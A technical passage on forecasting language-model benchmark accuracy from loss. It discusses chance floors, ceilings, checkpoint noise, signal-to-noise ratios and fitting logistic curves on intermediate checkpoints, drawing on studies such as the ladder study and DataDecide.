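Attractive wrong answers lower the floor. If a model picks such an answer on 14% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it scores 0.86 × 25%, or 21.5%, which is the measured floor for ARC-Challenge. That benchmark contains such answers by design, because it includes only questions that two simple programs, one using text retrieval and the other word co-occurrence, both answered incorrectly. The remaining questions went into ARC-Easy, where the measured floor is above 25%.

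An unbalanced answer key can have a much larger effect. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, tested a small model before and after reducing most of its weights to three possible values. Both versions scored 62.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because both gave the same answer to every question, and that answer was the more common one in the key. Random guessing would be expected to score 50%, and always giving the other answer would score 37.3%. A weak model that switches from always giving one answer to always giving the other during training can therefore gain or lose 25 points without learning anything, which may be one reason BoolQ was too noisy for the ladder study's main forecasts.

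Malik and colleagues saw the same problem in the lettered format. Their reduced model chose A on 13,852 of the 14,042 MMLU questions and scored 22.97%. This is more than five standard errors below 25%, so A must be the correct letter less than a quarter of the time. To avoid mistaking repeated answers for ability, they require a score to be at least two standard errors above both nominal chance and the score from always giving the most common answer. They also check balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each answer class. On BoolQ, a model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

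### Rescaled accuracy

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties* uses measured chance to put multiple-choice scores on a scale from 0 for a guesser to 1 for a perfect model:

Q′ = (Q − Qrandom) / (1 − Qrandom)

Q is the ordinary accuracy and Qrandom is the floor. Fitting a curve from 0 to 1 to these rescaled scores is equivalent to fixing c at Qrandom and u at 1, except that the two fits weight errors differently.

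The choice of floor matters most for weak models. When accuracy is rescaled so that the floor is 0 and a perfect score is 1, an accuracy of 30% on ARC-Challenge becomes 0.067 with the nominal floor of 25%, but 0.108 with the measured floor of 21.5%. For an accuracy of 80%, the rescaled values are 0.733 and 0.745.

The Apple team also left out runs that scored less than five points above the floor when fitting its power law for direct forecasts, because the larger variance of these low scores disturbed the fit. The power law uses the logarithm of Q′, which magnifies errors near the floor. An error of one point changes Q′ by 20% for a model five points above the floor, but by only 2% for a model 50 points above it. The sampling error in accuracy itself is smaller at 25% than at 50% on a four-option test, so it does not explain the problem.

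Such a cutoff introduces its own bias. If a benchmark has 500 questions and a model's true accuracy is four points above the floor, its measured score will pass a five-point cutoff about 30% of the time, and every score that passes will be too high. The team used a looser cutoff for its more flexible curve, the broken neural scaling law, keeping every score above chance because this helped locate the curve's lower end.

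### When a fixed floor does harm

A fixed floor is safest when the data lie well above it. Sun and colleagues fitted many of their curves to strong open models, whose scores give little information about the floor, so estimating it would have added an uncertain constant for little benefit. They forecast averages over groups of benchmarks, so each group's floor is the average of its benchmarks' floors. For their reasoning group, HellaSwag and PIQA, that would be 37.5% if both are scored by ordinary accuracy.

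Fixing the floor at the wrong value hurts the forecast when many of the models score close to the floor. On Social IQa, the ladder study's curve gives about 42% for the smallest run and 53% for the largest. A curve through the same two points with its floor fixed at nominal chance, 33.3%, can't be nearly flat at 42%, so its steepness has to fall from 7.2 to about 3.4. At the loss that step one predicts for the 7B target, this curve gives 56%, compared with 59% for the published curve. The model actually scored about 60%, so using nominal chance would have made this forecast worse. The 3.4 and 56% are rough estimates from two points on the published curve, not results of a new fit to all the checkpoints.

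ARC-Challenge has the opposite problem. Its scores of 22% to 24% lie below the lowest point of a curve with a 25% floor. To get closer to them, the fit keeps the curve flat for longer and then makes it climb more steeply, which tends to make forecasts at lower losses too high. Setting the floor to the accuracy measured on tiny models avoids both errors, provided that those models use the same prompts and scoring method as the models in the forecast.

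### What a score near chance reveals about loss

Sampling error makes small differences near the floor hard to interpret. A score of 27% on OpenBookQA is about one standard error above the nominal chance level of 25%, so it is consistent with guessing. The same score on MMLU is more than five standard errors above that level.

The formula assumes that guesses are independent, but models' guesses often aren't. Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, scored 435 small models on 2,000 MMLU questions in the lettered format. The models had up to 355 million parameters and reflected different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. Independent guessing would give a standard deviation of about 19 correct answers between models, but every model was within five questions of 24.2%. The probabilities they gave to the letters differed on all 2,000 questions,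 yet the most probable letter never changed. Their accuracy therefore reflected a shared preference among the four letters and gave almost no information about how well they predicted text.

When models share a habit like this, averaging over more checkpoints gives a more precise estimate of the score the habit produces on these questions, but does not bring that score closer to nominal chance. This is a reason to measure the floor, or to fit it as a free parameter if enough of the data are on the flat part of the curve.

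A score near chance would reveal little about the loss even if the floor were known exactly. On the HellaSwag curve, an accuracy of 27% corresponds to a loss of about 1.11 bits per byte. Changing the accuracy by half a point in either direction, slightly more than the sampling error, gives losses from 1.07 to 1.16. At the curve's midpoint, the same change gives a range of only about 0.004 bits per byte, roughly a twentieth as wide. No finite loss corresponds to a score of 26%, the fitted floor.

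The same flat region appears with validation loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that MMLU accuracy stays around 25% whenever pretraining loss is above 2.2, and starts to rise only below that. From a score of 25%, a developer can infer that the loss is probably above 2.2, but not whether it is 2.3 or 3.

### Ceilings and the artificial point at zero loss

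Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling u but not the floor c. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, but a random guesser's expected score stays the same because a guess is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. If a question has two equally good answers and the key accepts only one, a perfect model with no reason to prefer the keyed answer loses half a point on average.

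Like the floor, the ceiling is difficult to estimate because it requires data from a flat part of the curve, in this case from very strong models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* tested a free ceiling in its direct forecasts by adding a constant E to the power law, which caps accuracy at exp(−E). The fitted ceiling was 0.903 for PIQA and 0.912 for HellaSwag. The average error on larger runs fell from 1.5 to 0.2 points on PIQA and from 3.0 to 0.8 points on HellaSwag.

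On WinoGrande, however, the fitted maximum was 0.776, and the error did not improve. The team thought this maximum was unlikely to be correct because the fitted models were still far from a perfect score. For seven of the twelve benchmarks, the fitted maximum stayed at 1. A lower ceiling can improve a forecast, but it does not reliably show how many questions are bad. The team recommends comparing it with the number of incorrect or ambiguous questions that people find by checking the benchmark.

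Bhagia and colleagues had no models near the ceiling when they made their forecasts. They added an artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy, which they say helps prevent degenerate fits when the data are very noisy or the ladder models are too small to do well on a task. It is only one of about 1,400 points, but it has some influence because no other point is near that end of the curve.

Not all the fitted curves pass through this point. The CommonsenseQA curve has a ceiling of 1.00 but rises so slowly that it reaches only 93% at zero loss. The artificial point alone is unlikely to have put seven of the eight ceilings at exactly 1.00, so the fitting program probably also capped the constants.

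For task loss, the artificial point is correct by definition. Zero loss means that the model gives the keyed answer a probability of 1 on every question, so accuracy must be 100%, even if the key contains mistakes, because loss and accuracy use the same key. A model that gave more probability to the right answer than to a mistaken keyed one would have a task loss above zero. For validation loss, the point is an assumption, because that loss does not involve the benchmark's answers.

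## Why loss is a steadier measurement than accuracy

The two-step forecast predicts loss first because loss changes more regularly than accuracy as models grow. Researchers usually give three reasons. First, loss averages graded values over many tokens, while accuracy marks each question only right or wrong. Second, accuracy counts only the top-scoring answer, so when two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can flip the mark. Third, accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss on the correct answer does not include. All three are mathematically correct, but the third matters most, and the measured advantage of loss is smaller than it first appears.

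### Graded values and single marks

Suppose a model raises the probability of a correct answer from 5% to 20%. Its loss on that answer falls by 2 bits, but if a wrong answer stays at 50%, the model still scores zero on the question. Loss can therefore reflect progress on nearly every question, while accuracy changes only on the few where the model's top answer changes. On OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, accuracy can only move in steps of 0.2 percentage points.

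Task loss also averages over the tokens within each answer. The correct ending in the dog example has 43 characters, or about 11 tokens. If that is typical, task loss on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions averages over roughly 100,000 token predictions. BoolQ gains almost nothing from this because its answers are single words, "yes" or "no". Validation loss covers whole documents, so it can average over far more tokens than any benchmark contains.

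Averaging removes noise only to the extent that the errors are independent. Here they are not, because every prediction comes from the same parameters, so one training update can shift thousands of predictions in the same direction. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) drew random subsets of questions from six benchmarks to test how much a larger benchmark reduces noise. Scores became steadier as the subsets grew to about 1,000 questions, but some benchmarks gained little beyond that. A machine-written benchmark with about 30,000 questions had the highest checkpoint noise of the six, and its full score was less steady than a score from 300 ARC-Easy questions.

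Checkpoint noise also differs from the sampling error that matters near the floor. All checkpoints are tested on the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain why neighbouring checkpoints score differently.

### Near-ties

The following invented probabilities are for one four-option question at three points in a training run. The other two wrong answers stay at 0.10 and 0.05. For simplicity, the loss is not divided by the length of the answer.

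| Training step | Correct answer | Closest wrong answer | Loss in nats | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.300 | 0.299 | 1.204 | 1 |
| 10,200 | 0.299 | 0.300 | 1.207 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 0.310 | 0.320 | 1.171 | 0 |

Between steps 10,000 and 10,200, the loss on the question rises by about 0.3% and its mark drops from 1 to 0. On a benchmark with 500 questions, this raises the average loss by less than 0.00001 nats but lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

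Such flips partly cancel, since some questions turn right while others turn wrong. If m of a benchmark's M questions are so close to a tie that each comes out right half the time, independently of the others, they give accuracy a standard deviation of

√m / (2M)

With 50 such questions out of 500, this is 0.7 points. It falls below 0.2 points with the same proportion of a larger benchmark, 1,000 out of 10,000, so near-ties are mainly a problem for small benchmarks.

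### The wrong answers

In the dog example, a wrong answer overtook the correct one while task loss stayed the same. Loss can even fall when this happens, as it does between steps 10,000 and 15,000 in the table above.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters. They broke the calculation of accuracy into steps and checked after each one how closely the result still followed training compute. They used five families of open models:

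- Pythia, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and eight checkpoints of each
- Cerebras-GPT, with seven sizes from 111 million to 13 billion
- OLMo, with checkpoints at 1 and 7 billion
- INCITE, with checkpoints at 7 billion
- LLM360, with 13 checkpoints of its 7-billion-parameter model Amber

For each question, they calculated the correlation between compute and the model's score on that question across the models and checkpoints of a family. Each benchmark therefore gives a distribution of correlations. The table shows rank correlations for ARC-Challenge, their main example.

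| Quantity for one question | What the step does | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | starting point | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | undoes the logarithm | about 90% |
| Share of the correct answer among the options | brings in the wrong answers | about 40% |
| Brier score | squares the distance of each share from 0 or 1 | about 40% |
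| Accuracy | keeps only whether the correct answer ranks first | lower again |

Undoing the logarithm doesn't change the correlation here because it leaves the models in the same order. The correlation drops sharply when the correct answer's probability is divided by the total for all the options. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the distribution, the full ordering of correlations, from log-probability (highest) to accuracy (lowest), held in at least 82% of cases.

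The probabilities of correct and wrong answers both tend to rise with compute, presumably because a better model assigns higher probability to all the plausible answers. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of wrong answers can vary by several orders of magnitude.

Part of the final drop in correlation, from the options' shares to accuracy, occurs because each answer is scored 0 or 1. Even if every model below a certain compute gets a question wrong and every model above it gets it right, the rank correlation between compute and score is only √(3p(1 − p)) when there are many models, where p is the share of models that answer correctly. This correlation is at most 0.87, and it is below 0.75 whenever p is under a quarter or over three quarters. A low correlation for accuracy therefore does not always mean erratic behaviour. The drop at the previous step can't be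 explained this way, because the share of the correct answer is continuous.

These correlations are for single questions, but a forecast is of the average over a benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging does not solve the problem. In their view, a shift of probability between wrong answers matters only if one of them can compete with the correct answer, so shifts in opposite directions need not cancel. The ladder study suggests that the averages are more regular than this argument implies. After smoothing over neighbouring checkpoints, Bhagia and colleagues fitted accuracy as a function of task loss with an average relative error of 0.4% to 2.6%, depending on the benchmark. But all their ladder models were trained on the same data mixture, which may keep the relation between wrong and correct answers stable.

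In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which seem to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps can result from the choice of metric or from tests with too few questions, and that continuous metrics often show steady improvement in the same models. The 2024 result limits this argument, because it shows that a continuous metric is not enough to make a benchmark predictable. The Brier score is continuous, but it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers, and switching to it from accuracy recovers only a little of the lost correlation.

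### Checkpoint noise in the ladder study

Bhagia and colleagues measured checkpoint noise as the standard deviation of task loss and accuracy on each benchmark over the last ten checkpoints of the largest and longest ladder run. The relative figures are this standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column was calculated from their published curves by multiplying the noise in loss by the slope of the curve at the model's average loss.

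| Benchmark | Loss, bits per byte | Loss, relative | Accuracy, points | Accuracy, relative | Loss noise converted to accuracy points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 0.34% | 0.95 | 2.51% | 0.27 |
| PIQA | 0.0019 | 0.19% | 0.24 | 0.31% | 0.11 |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 0.23% | 0.32 | 0.61% | 0.20 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.0045 | 0.66% | 0.43 | 0.61% | 0.30 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0037 | 0.40% | 0.40 | 1.00% | 0.29 |
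| CommonsenseQA | 0.0056 | 0.56% | 0.35 | 0.55% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 0.09% | 0.16 | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| MMLU | 0.0026 | 0.26% | 0.10 | 0.28% | 0.11 |
| BoolQ | 0.0068 | 1.76% | 1.86 | 2.86% | no published curve |
| WinoGrande | 0.0115 | 0.75% | 0.48 | 0.77% | no published curve |

In relative terms, loss is steadier than accuracy on eight of the ten benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. Accuracy is steadier on ARC-Easy and slightly steadier on CommonsenseQA.

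But relative deviations can't show whether loss is steadier than accuracy, because they depend on where each scale has its zero. The model gets about 70% of ARC-Easy right. If we report its error rate of about 30% instead, the same noise of 0.43 points becomes a relative deviation of 1.5%, and loss looks much steadier than accuracy on this benchmark too. The choice of zero also matters for loss. On OpenBookQA, loss averages about 1.38 bits per byte, and the fitted scaling law treats 1.20 of that as an unavoidable constant, E. The noise in loss is 0.34% of the full average but 2.6% of the remaining 0.18.

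To compare the noise in loss and accuracy, we can convert the noise in loss to accuracy points. Accuracy is then about 3.5 times as noisy as loss on OpenBookQA and about twice as noisy on PIQA. The difference is modest on the other small benchmarks and disappears on HellaSwag and MMLU, the only two with more than 10,000 questions. This is consistent with near-ties adding noise to accuracy when answers flip between right and wrong. With that many questions, the flips mostly average out, and the remaining noise probably comes from changes in the model as a whole, which affect loss and accuracy alike.

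Small differences in the table mean little because ten checkpoints give only a rough estimate of noise. Heineman and colleagues checked this by resampling 30 checkpoints of a 7B model. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation from a sample of ten was within 20% of the standard deviation from all 30 checkpoints 65% of the time.

Independent flips on about 90 tied questions out of 500 would account for the noise on OpenBookQA, but they can't explain the noise on BoolQ. BoolQ's standard deviation is 1.86 points, while the formula above gives only 0.87 points even if all 3,270 questions are exact ties. Many BoolQ answers must be changing together, perhaps through the switching between "yes" and "no" described earlier.

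Noise in a benchmark's loss is a weak guide to how large the error will be when the curve converts loss to accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the two over ten benchmarks, using the 7B target's true loss for the conversion. Most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which has both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Among the other nine benchmarks, the correlation is about 0.33.

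### Noise and the spread between models

A steady measurement is useful only if it also separates the models a developer wants to compare. Suppose models trained on two corpora have true scores that differ by d, and noise gives each measured score a standard deviation of s. If the noise is normally distributed and independent, the chance of ranking the corpora correctly is Φ(d / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d and s are both 1 point, this chance is 76%. Halving s or doubling d raises it to 92%.

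DataDecide, by Magnusson and colleagues, plots noise and spread for models with 150 million parameters. Noise is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds, and spread is the standard deviation between the average scores of the 25 corpora. A benchmark can be predictable because its noise is low, as with MMLU, or because its spread is wide, as with ARC-Easy. Noise remains considerable at the 1B size, where for some corpora the standard deviation between runs is up to 2 points on most benchmarks. Averaging three such runs still leaves an uncertainty of about 1.2 points in the score that the small models are used to predict.

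Heineman and colleagues combined noise and spread into one number:

signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest score − lowest score) / mean score] / [standard deviation over the last checkpoints / mean score]

The ratio's numerator compares different models trained with similar compute, and its denominator comes from the checkpoints of a single run, averaged over several runs where available. The two means nearly cancel, so using error instead of accuracy barely changes the ratio. Checkpoint noise is used in place of the variation between complete training runs, which takes much more compute to measure. This substitution was tested on ten 1B models trained with different starting parameters and ten trained with different data orders. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order.

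Across the OLMES benchmarks, decision accuracy did not correlate with signal or noise alone, but it did correlate with the ratio of signal to noise, with a correlation of 0.79. For example, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost equal signals, at 0.056 and 0.054, but CommonsenseQA had more than twice the noise, and its decision accuracy varied more with the choice of checkpoints.

A benchmark can become less noisy and less useful at the same time. On HellaSwag, checkpoint noise fell from 0.005 for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters to 0.003 for one with 32 billion. Over the same range, the spread between open models of similar compute fell from 0.180 to 0.028, because the models all approached the top of the scale. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore dropped from about 40 to 8.

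The table shows the effect of replacing accuracy with task loss, measured in bits per byte. The ratios are for 1B-parameter models, and decision accuracy is for predictions from 150M-parameter models to 1B-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, loss | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
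| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 2.1 | 24.2 | 65.7% | 82.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |

This is better evidence than the relative deviations that loss is steady. The ratio rises on nine of the ten benchmarks, often severalfold, and decision accuracy rises on seven. MMLU's loss and accuracy were about equally noisy in the ladder study, so its higher ratio here suggests that loss can also raise the ratio by spreading the corpora further apart.

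The exceptions show that a high ratio does not guarantee high decision accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio increases nearly eightfold, but decision accuracy falls by three points. BoolQ has the highest ratio when measured by loss, but one of the lowest decision accuracies. One possible reason is that models trained on different corpora differ greatly in how readily they produce a bare "yes" or "no", and this difference changes with model size. On WinoGrande, the ratio falls while decision accuracy rises by 25 points.

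### Steadiness and relevance

A measurement can have no checkpoint noise and still be useless for choosing between two corpora, as a model's parameter count is. Loss might be steady because it mostly reflects things that do not affect which answer ranks first. The table above cannot rule this out, because Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure at both sizes. The last column therefore shows how well a small model's loss predicts a large model's loss, but a developer who cares about accuracy needs to know whether small-model loss predicts large-model accuracy.

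Magnusson and colleagues tested something close to this, keeping the accuracy of the 1B models as the target and trying several measures on the smaller models. The last two columns apply their definitions to the invented question from the section on near-ties.

| Measure | Definition for one question | Step 10,000 | Step 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | probability of the correct answer | 0.300 | 0.310 |
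| Total probability | sum of the probabilities of all options | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Normalised correct probability | correct probability divided by total probability | 0.401 | 0.397 |
| Margin | correct probability minus that of the closest wrong answer | 0.001 | −0.010 |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct answer ranks first, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

Correct probability, like task loss, ignores the wrong answers, and total probability rises when they become more likely. Yet at most small sizes, both measures predicted which corpus was better at least as well as any other measure, with a clear benefit on five of the ten benchmarks. With such measures, decision accuracy on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag exceeded 80% using 0.01% of the target's compute, about the amount needed to train the 10-million-parameter model. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that total probability may indicate how much relevant text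 a model was trained on, since even the wrong options usually relate to the question's subject.

On the benchmarks where correct and total probability helped, their advantage shrank as the small models grew, because their decision accuracy stayed roughly flat while that of the other measures rose. Once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the measures that behave like it tended to overtake correct and total probability, which sometimes became worse at this stage.

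A trade-off between two kinds of error would explain the crossover. A tiny model's accuracy is the right quantity to measure, but it is too noisy. Correct probability is less noisy, but some corpora raise it without helping the model rank the correct answers first, and training a larger model does not remove that mismatch. When the small model is nearly as large as the target, its accuracy is precise enough to be the better predictor.

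Normalised correct probability and margin help to explain why accuracy is hard to predict from small models. Both are continuous, so a near-tie barely affects them, yet their decision accuracy follows that of accuracy rather than that of correct probability. Like accuracy, they penalise probable wrong answers. This agrees with the Brier-score result of Schaeffer and colleagues, obtained with other models and a different test, that including the wrong answers changes a measurement's behaviour more than rounding it to right or wrong does. The wrong answers make accuracy harder to predict, but they are also part of what it measures, so a forecast that leaves them out of its first step has to account for them in the second.

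Two mathematics benchmarks in DataDecide, which require written answers, show that a steady measurement can still predict accuracy poorly. Correct probability on small models predicted which corpus in a pair would have the higher correct probability at 1B more than 80% of the time, but it predicted which would have the higher accuracy at 1B little better than chance.

Validation loss is less directly related to the benchmark than any of these measures, but researchers still rely on it when their models are small. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of altering training text to delay overfitting, using models with 150 million parameters trained for many passes over the same 75 million tokens. It ranks the methods by validation loss because benchmark scores were too noisy at this size. All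 seven methods gave lower loss and higher average accuracy over five benchmarks than the baseline.

The finer ranking by loss did not match the ranking by accuracy. The model with the lowest loss, 3.792, averaged 42.9%, while a model with a loss of 3.870 averaged 43.3%. The accuracy gap comes entirely from COPA, a set of 100 questions on cause and effect, where the second model got two more right. Both models averaged 39.1% on the other four benchmarks.

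The PIQA results are harder to dismiss, because six of the seven altered models scored 2 to 4 points below the baseline despite their lower loss. But each difference has a sampling error of up to about 1.7 points, and all six comparisons use the same baseline score. If the baseline scored high by chance, that could explain much of the pattern.

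## Fitting on intermediate checkpoints instead of final scores

Researchers can fit the logistic curve to only the final checkpoint of each small run or to all the checkpoints saved during training. In the ladder study, including the intermediate checkpoints raised the number of loss-accuracy pairs per benchmark from 16 to about 1,400.

### The step-two fit in the ladder study

Bhagia and colleagues saved checkpoints at wider intervals in longer runs. Dividing the number of training steps by these intervals gives roughly the following numbers of checkpoints:

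| Model size | 1x run | 2x run | 5x run | 10x run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 36 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 255 |
| 370M | 47 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 332 |
| 760M | 58 | 116 | 116 | 116 | 406 |
| 1.3B | 81 | 163 | 163 | 163 | 570 |

The fit excludes the first 10% of each run because those checkpoints were quite noisy, which leaves about 1,400 of the 1,563 checkpoints. In the 1x runs, half of the excluded part is warm-up, when the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) is still rising to its peak.

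Next, they smoothed both loss and accuracy with a moving average over five checkpoints of the same run. If the noise in neighbouring checkpoints is independent, this divides its standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. On OpenBookQA, the noisiest of the eight benchmarks, the noise in accuracy would fall from about 0.95 points to 0.42. Smoothing slightly distorts the curve where it bends, because the average of five accuracies is not exactly the accuracy at the average loss. The distortion is largest where loss changes quickly, as it does at the start of a run, which is another reason to leave those checkpoints out.

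They then added the artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy and chose the four constants that minimise the mean squared error over the m points:

(1/m) Σi (Acc(Li) − Acci)²

This is nonlinear least squares. The fitting program starts from a guess for the constants and adjusts them step by step until the error stops falling. It can stop at a solution that is not the best one, because the error of an S-curve can have several local minima. Rewriting the curve makes this easier to check:

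Acc(L) = c(1 − s) + u s, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(k(L − L0)))

For any given k and L0, the logistic curve is linear in c and u, so ordinary regression can find their best-fitting values exactly. A researcher can therefore try a grid of values for k and L0, solve for c and u at each point, and check whether very different pairs of k and L0 fit almost equally well.

Given the 7B target's true task loss, the fitted curves predicted its accuracy with relative errors from 0.3% on MMLU to 8.2% on OpenBookQA.

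### What the extra points add

If only final checkpoints were used, each fit would have 16 points to estimate four constants, and many of those points would be near the floor. On MMLU, the published equations put about six of the 16 final scores within five points of the fitted floor of 26% and none above 40%, while the curve's midpoint is at 63%. One unusually high or low score among the few runs furthest from the floor could noticeably change the fitted steepness.

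Intermediate checkpoints reduce this dependence on single scores. They also fill the gaps between the final scores and extend the data towards higher losses, where the floor is. But a run's earlier checkpoints generally have higher losses than its final one, so they provide no information about the upper bend. On MMLU, all 1,400 points lie well below the midpoint. Only larger or better-trained models can provide the missing data, which is why the Llama 3 team added the Llama 2 models to its fit.

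A simpler way to use intermediate checkpoints is to average their scores. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) evaluated each run every 1,000 steps and reported the mean score over the second half of training. This mean is less noisy than a final score, but it describes a somewhat less trained model. The difference matters little when comparing two runs averaged the same way. A loss-to-accuracy curve avoids the problem because it pairs each checkpoint's accuracy with that checkpoint's loss.

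### Why step one usually uses only final checkpoints

The ladder study's scaling law for loss, L(N, D), uses the number of parameters and training tokens but not the learning rate, which changes during a run. After warm-up, the ladder models' learning rate falls on a cosine schedule to 10% of its peak at the end of the run. A high learning rate helps the model learn quickly but keeps its parameters fluctuating, so part of the improvement in loss appears only when the learning rate becomes low.

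The 190M model's 1x run ends after 3.8 billion tokens, with the learning rate at 10% of its peak. Its 10x run reaches 3.8 billion tokens a tenth of the way through training, when the learning rate is still about 98% of the peak. The scaling law predicts the same loss for both checkpoints because N and D are the same, but the checkpoint from the longer run will usually have a higher loss. Adding intermediate checkpoints like this one to a simple step-one fit would therefore bias it.

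Two recent studies show the effect on benchmark scores. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The intermediate checkpoints were consistently worse, including on mathematical reasoning. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three branches from the main run of an 8-billion-parameter model, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly in each branch once its learning rate began to decay.

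The main run of Bhagia and colleagues' 7B target model stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens, although its learning rate schedule was set for 5 trillion. To make the model comparable with the completed ladder runs, they trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to 10% of the peak.

For step one, one study used a single loss per run, averaged over the last five checkpoints. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues averaged the last 10% of checkpoints. They explain that accounting for the learning-rate schedule would add parameters to the formula, which would then take more runs to fit.

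*Universal scaling law* (2026) proposes a way around this restriction for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. It compares checkpoints that have completed the same fraction of their training runs. Loss at each fraction follows its own scaling law, but all these laws share one exponent for compute, so every checkpoint can be used to estimate the constants of step one.

Step two predicts accuracy from loss alone, without using the token count or learning rate. It treats a checkpoint with a loss of 0.80 halfway through a long run like a finished model with the same loss, so the learning rate schedule doesn't harm the fit as long as both have the same expected accuracy. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) relies on a similar assumption when it relates a model's losses on two different texts. Each of its fits pools 200 to 800 checkpoints from models with different sizes and seeds, at different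 stages of training.

The jumps in the LLM-jp-4 scores are compatible with this assumption if loss fell at the same time and the model moved along the curve. They would be a problem if accuracy rose more than the fall in loss predicts, because a curve fitted mainly to checkpoints taken at high learning rates would then give forecasts that are too low for a finished model. Bhagia and colleagues observed that intermediate and final checkpoints tend to lie on the same curve, which supports the assumption, though only from visual inspection of one family of models. Testing whether the final checkpoints lie above the fitted curve on average would be a more sensitive check.

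### Evidence from scaling laws for loss

The largest test of fitting on intermediate checkpoints concerns the first step, predicting loss from scale. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected training losses for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. They held out the largest model in each family and tried to predict its loss from the smaller ones. Fits to intermediate checkpoints were generally much more accurate than fits to final losses alone.

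This result seems to contradict the argument about learning rates, but it has two likely explanations. First, some families, including Pythia, train every size on the same number of tokens. Their final checkpoints alone can't be used to estimate how loss depends on the amount of data, so a biased estimate from intermediate checkpoints may be better than none. Second, Choshen and colleagues tested their forecasts on several checkpoints near the end of the largest model's training, not just the last, which favours fits that include intermediate checkpoints. They assumed that the learning rate schedule had a negligible effect, and suggest that this assumption may explain some of their inconsistent results.

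They also recommend leaving out the start of training. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error exceeded 15% with all checkpoints but fell to 4–10% without those from the first 10 billion tokens. Removing fewer tokens gave noisier results, and removing more made little difference. The 10-billion-token cutoff can't be applied directly to the ladder study, whose shortest run has only 3.8 billion tokens.

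Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, found a less consistent benefit. For their own models, from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and a second published set, they fitted scaling laws to final checkpoints alone, to all checkpoints, and to those left after removing the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run. Including intermediate checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable and brought them closer to the results of Hoffmann and colleagues, but Li and colleagues call the effect unreliable because it depended on other choices in the fit. Closeness to an earlier law is not the same as forecast accuracy, so this result only partly conflicts with that of Choshen and colleagues.

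Neither study shows how much intermediate checkpoints improve step two. The learning-rate problem should be smaller in that step, so the benefit may be more consistent, but this is an inference.

### The variants in DataDecide

Magnusson and colleagues tested several versions of the two-step fit on accuracy. For each corpus, they fitted the equations to all models below 1B parameters and predicted the 1B model's accuracy. Their basic version uses L(C) for step one and all checkpoints, including intermediate ones, for step two. The prediction errors are averages over benchmarks and corpora.

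| Version of the fit | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 6.5% | 3.1 points |
| Later half of checkpoints only in step two | 5.9% | 2.9 points |
| Artificial point at zero loss | 6.0% | 2.8 points |
| Later half and artificial point | 5.6% | 2.6 points |
| Step one without the constant E | 6.5% | 3.2 points |
| Step one with separate terms for N and D | 230.8% | 65.4 points |

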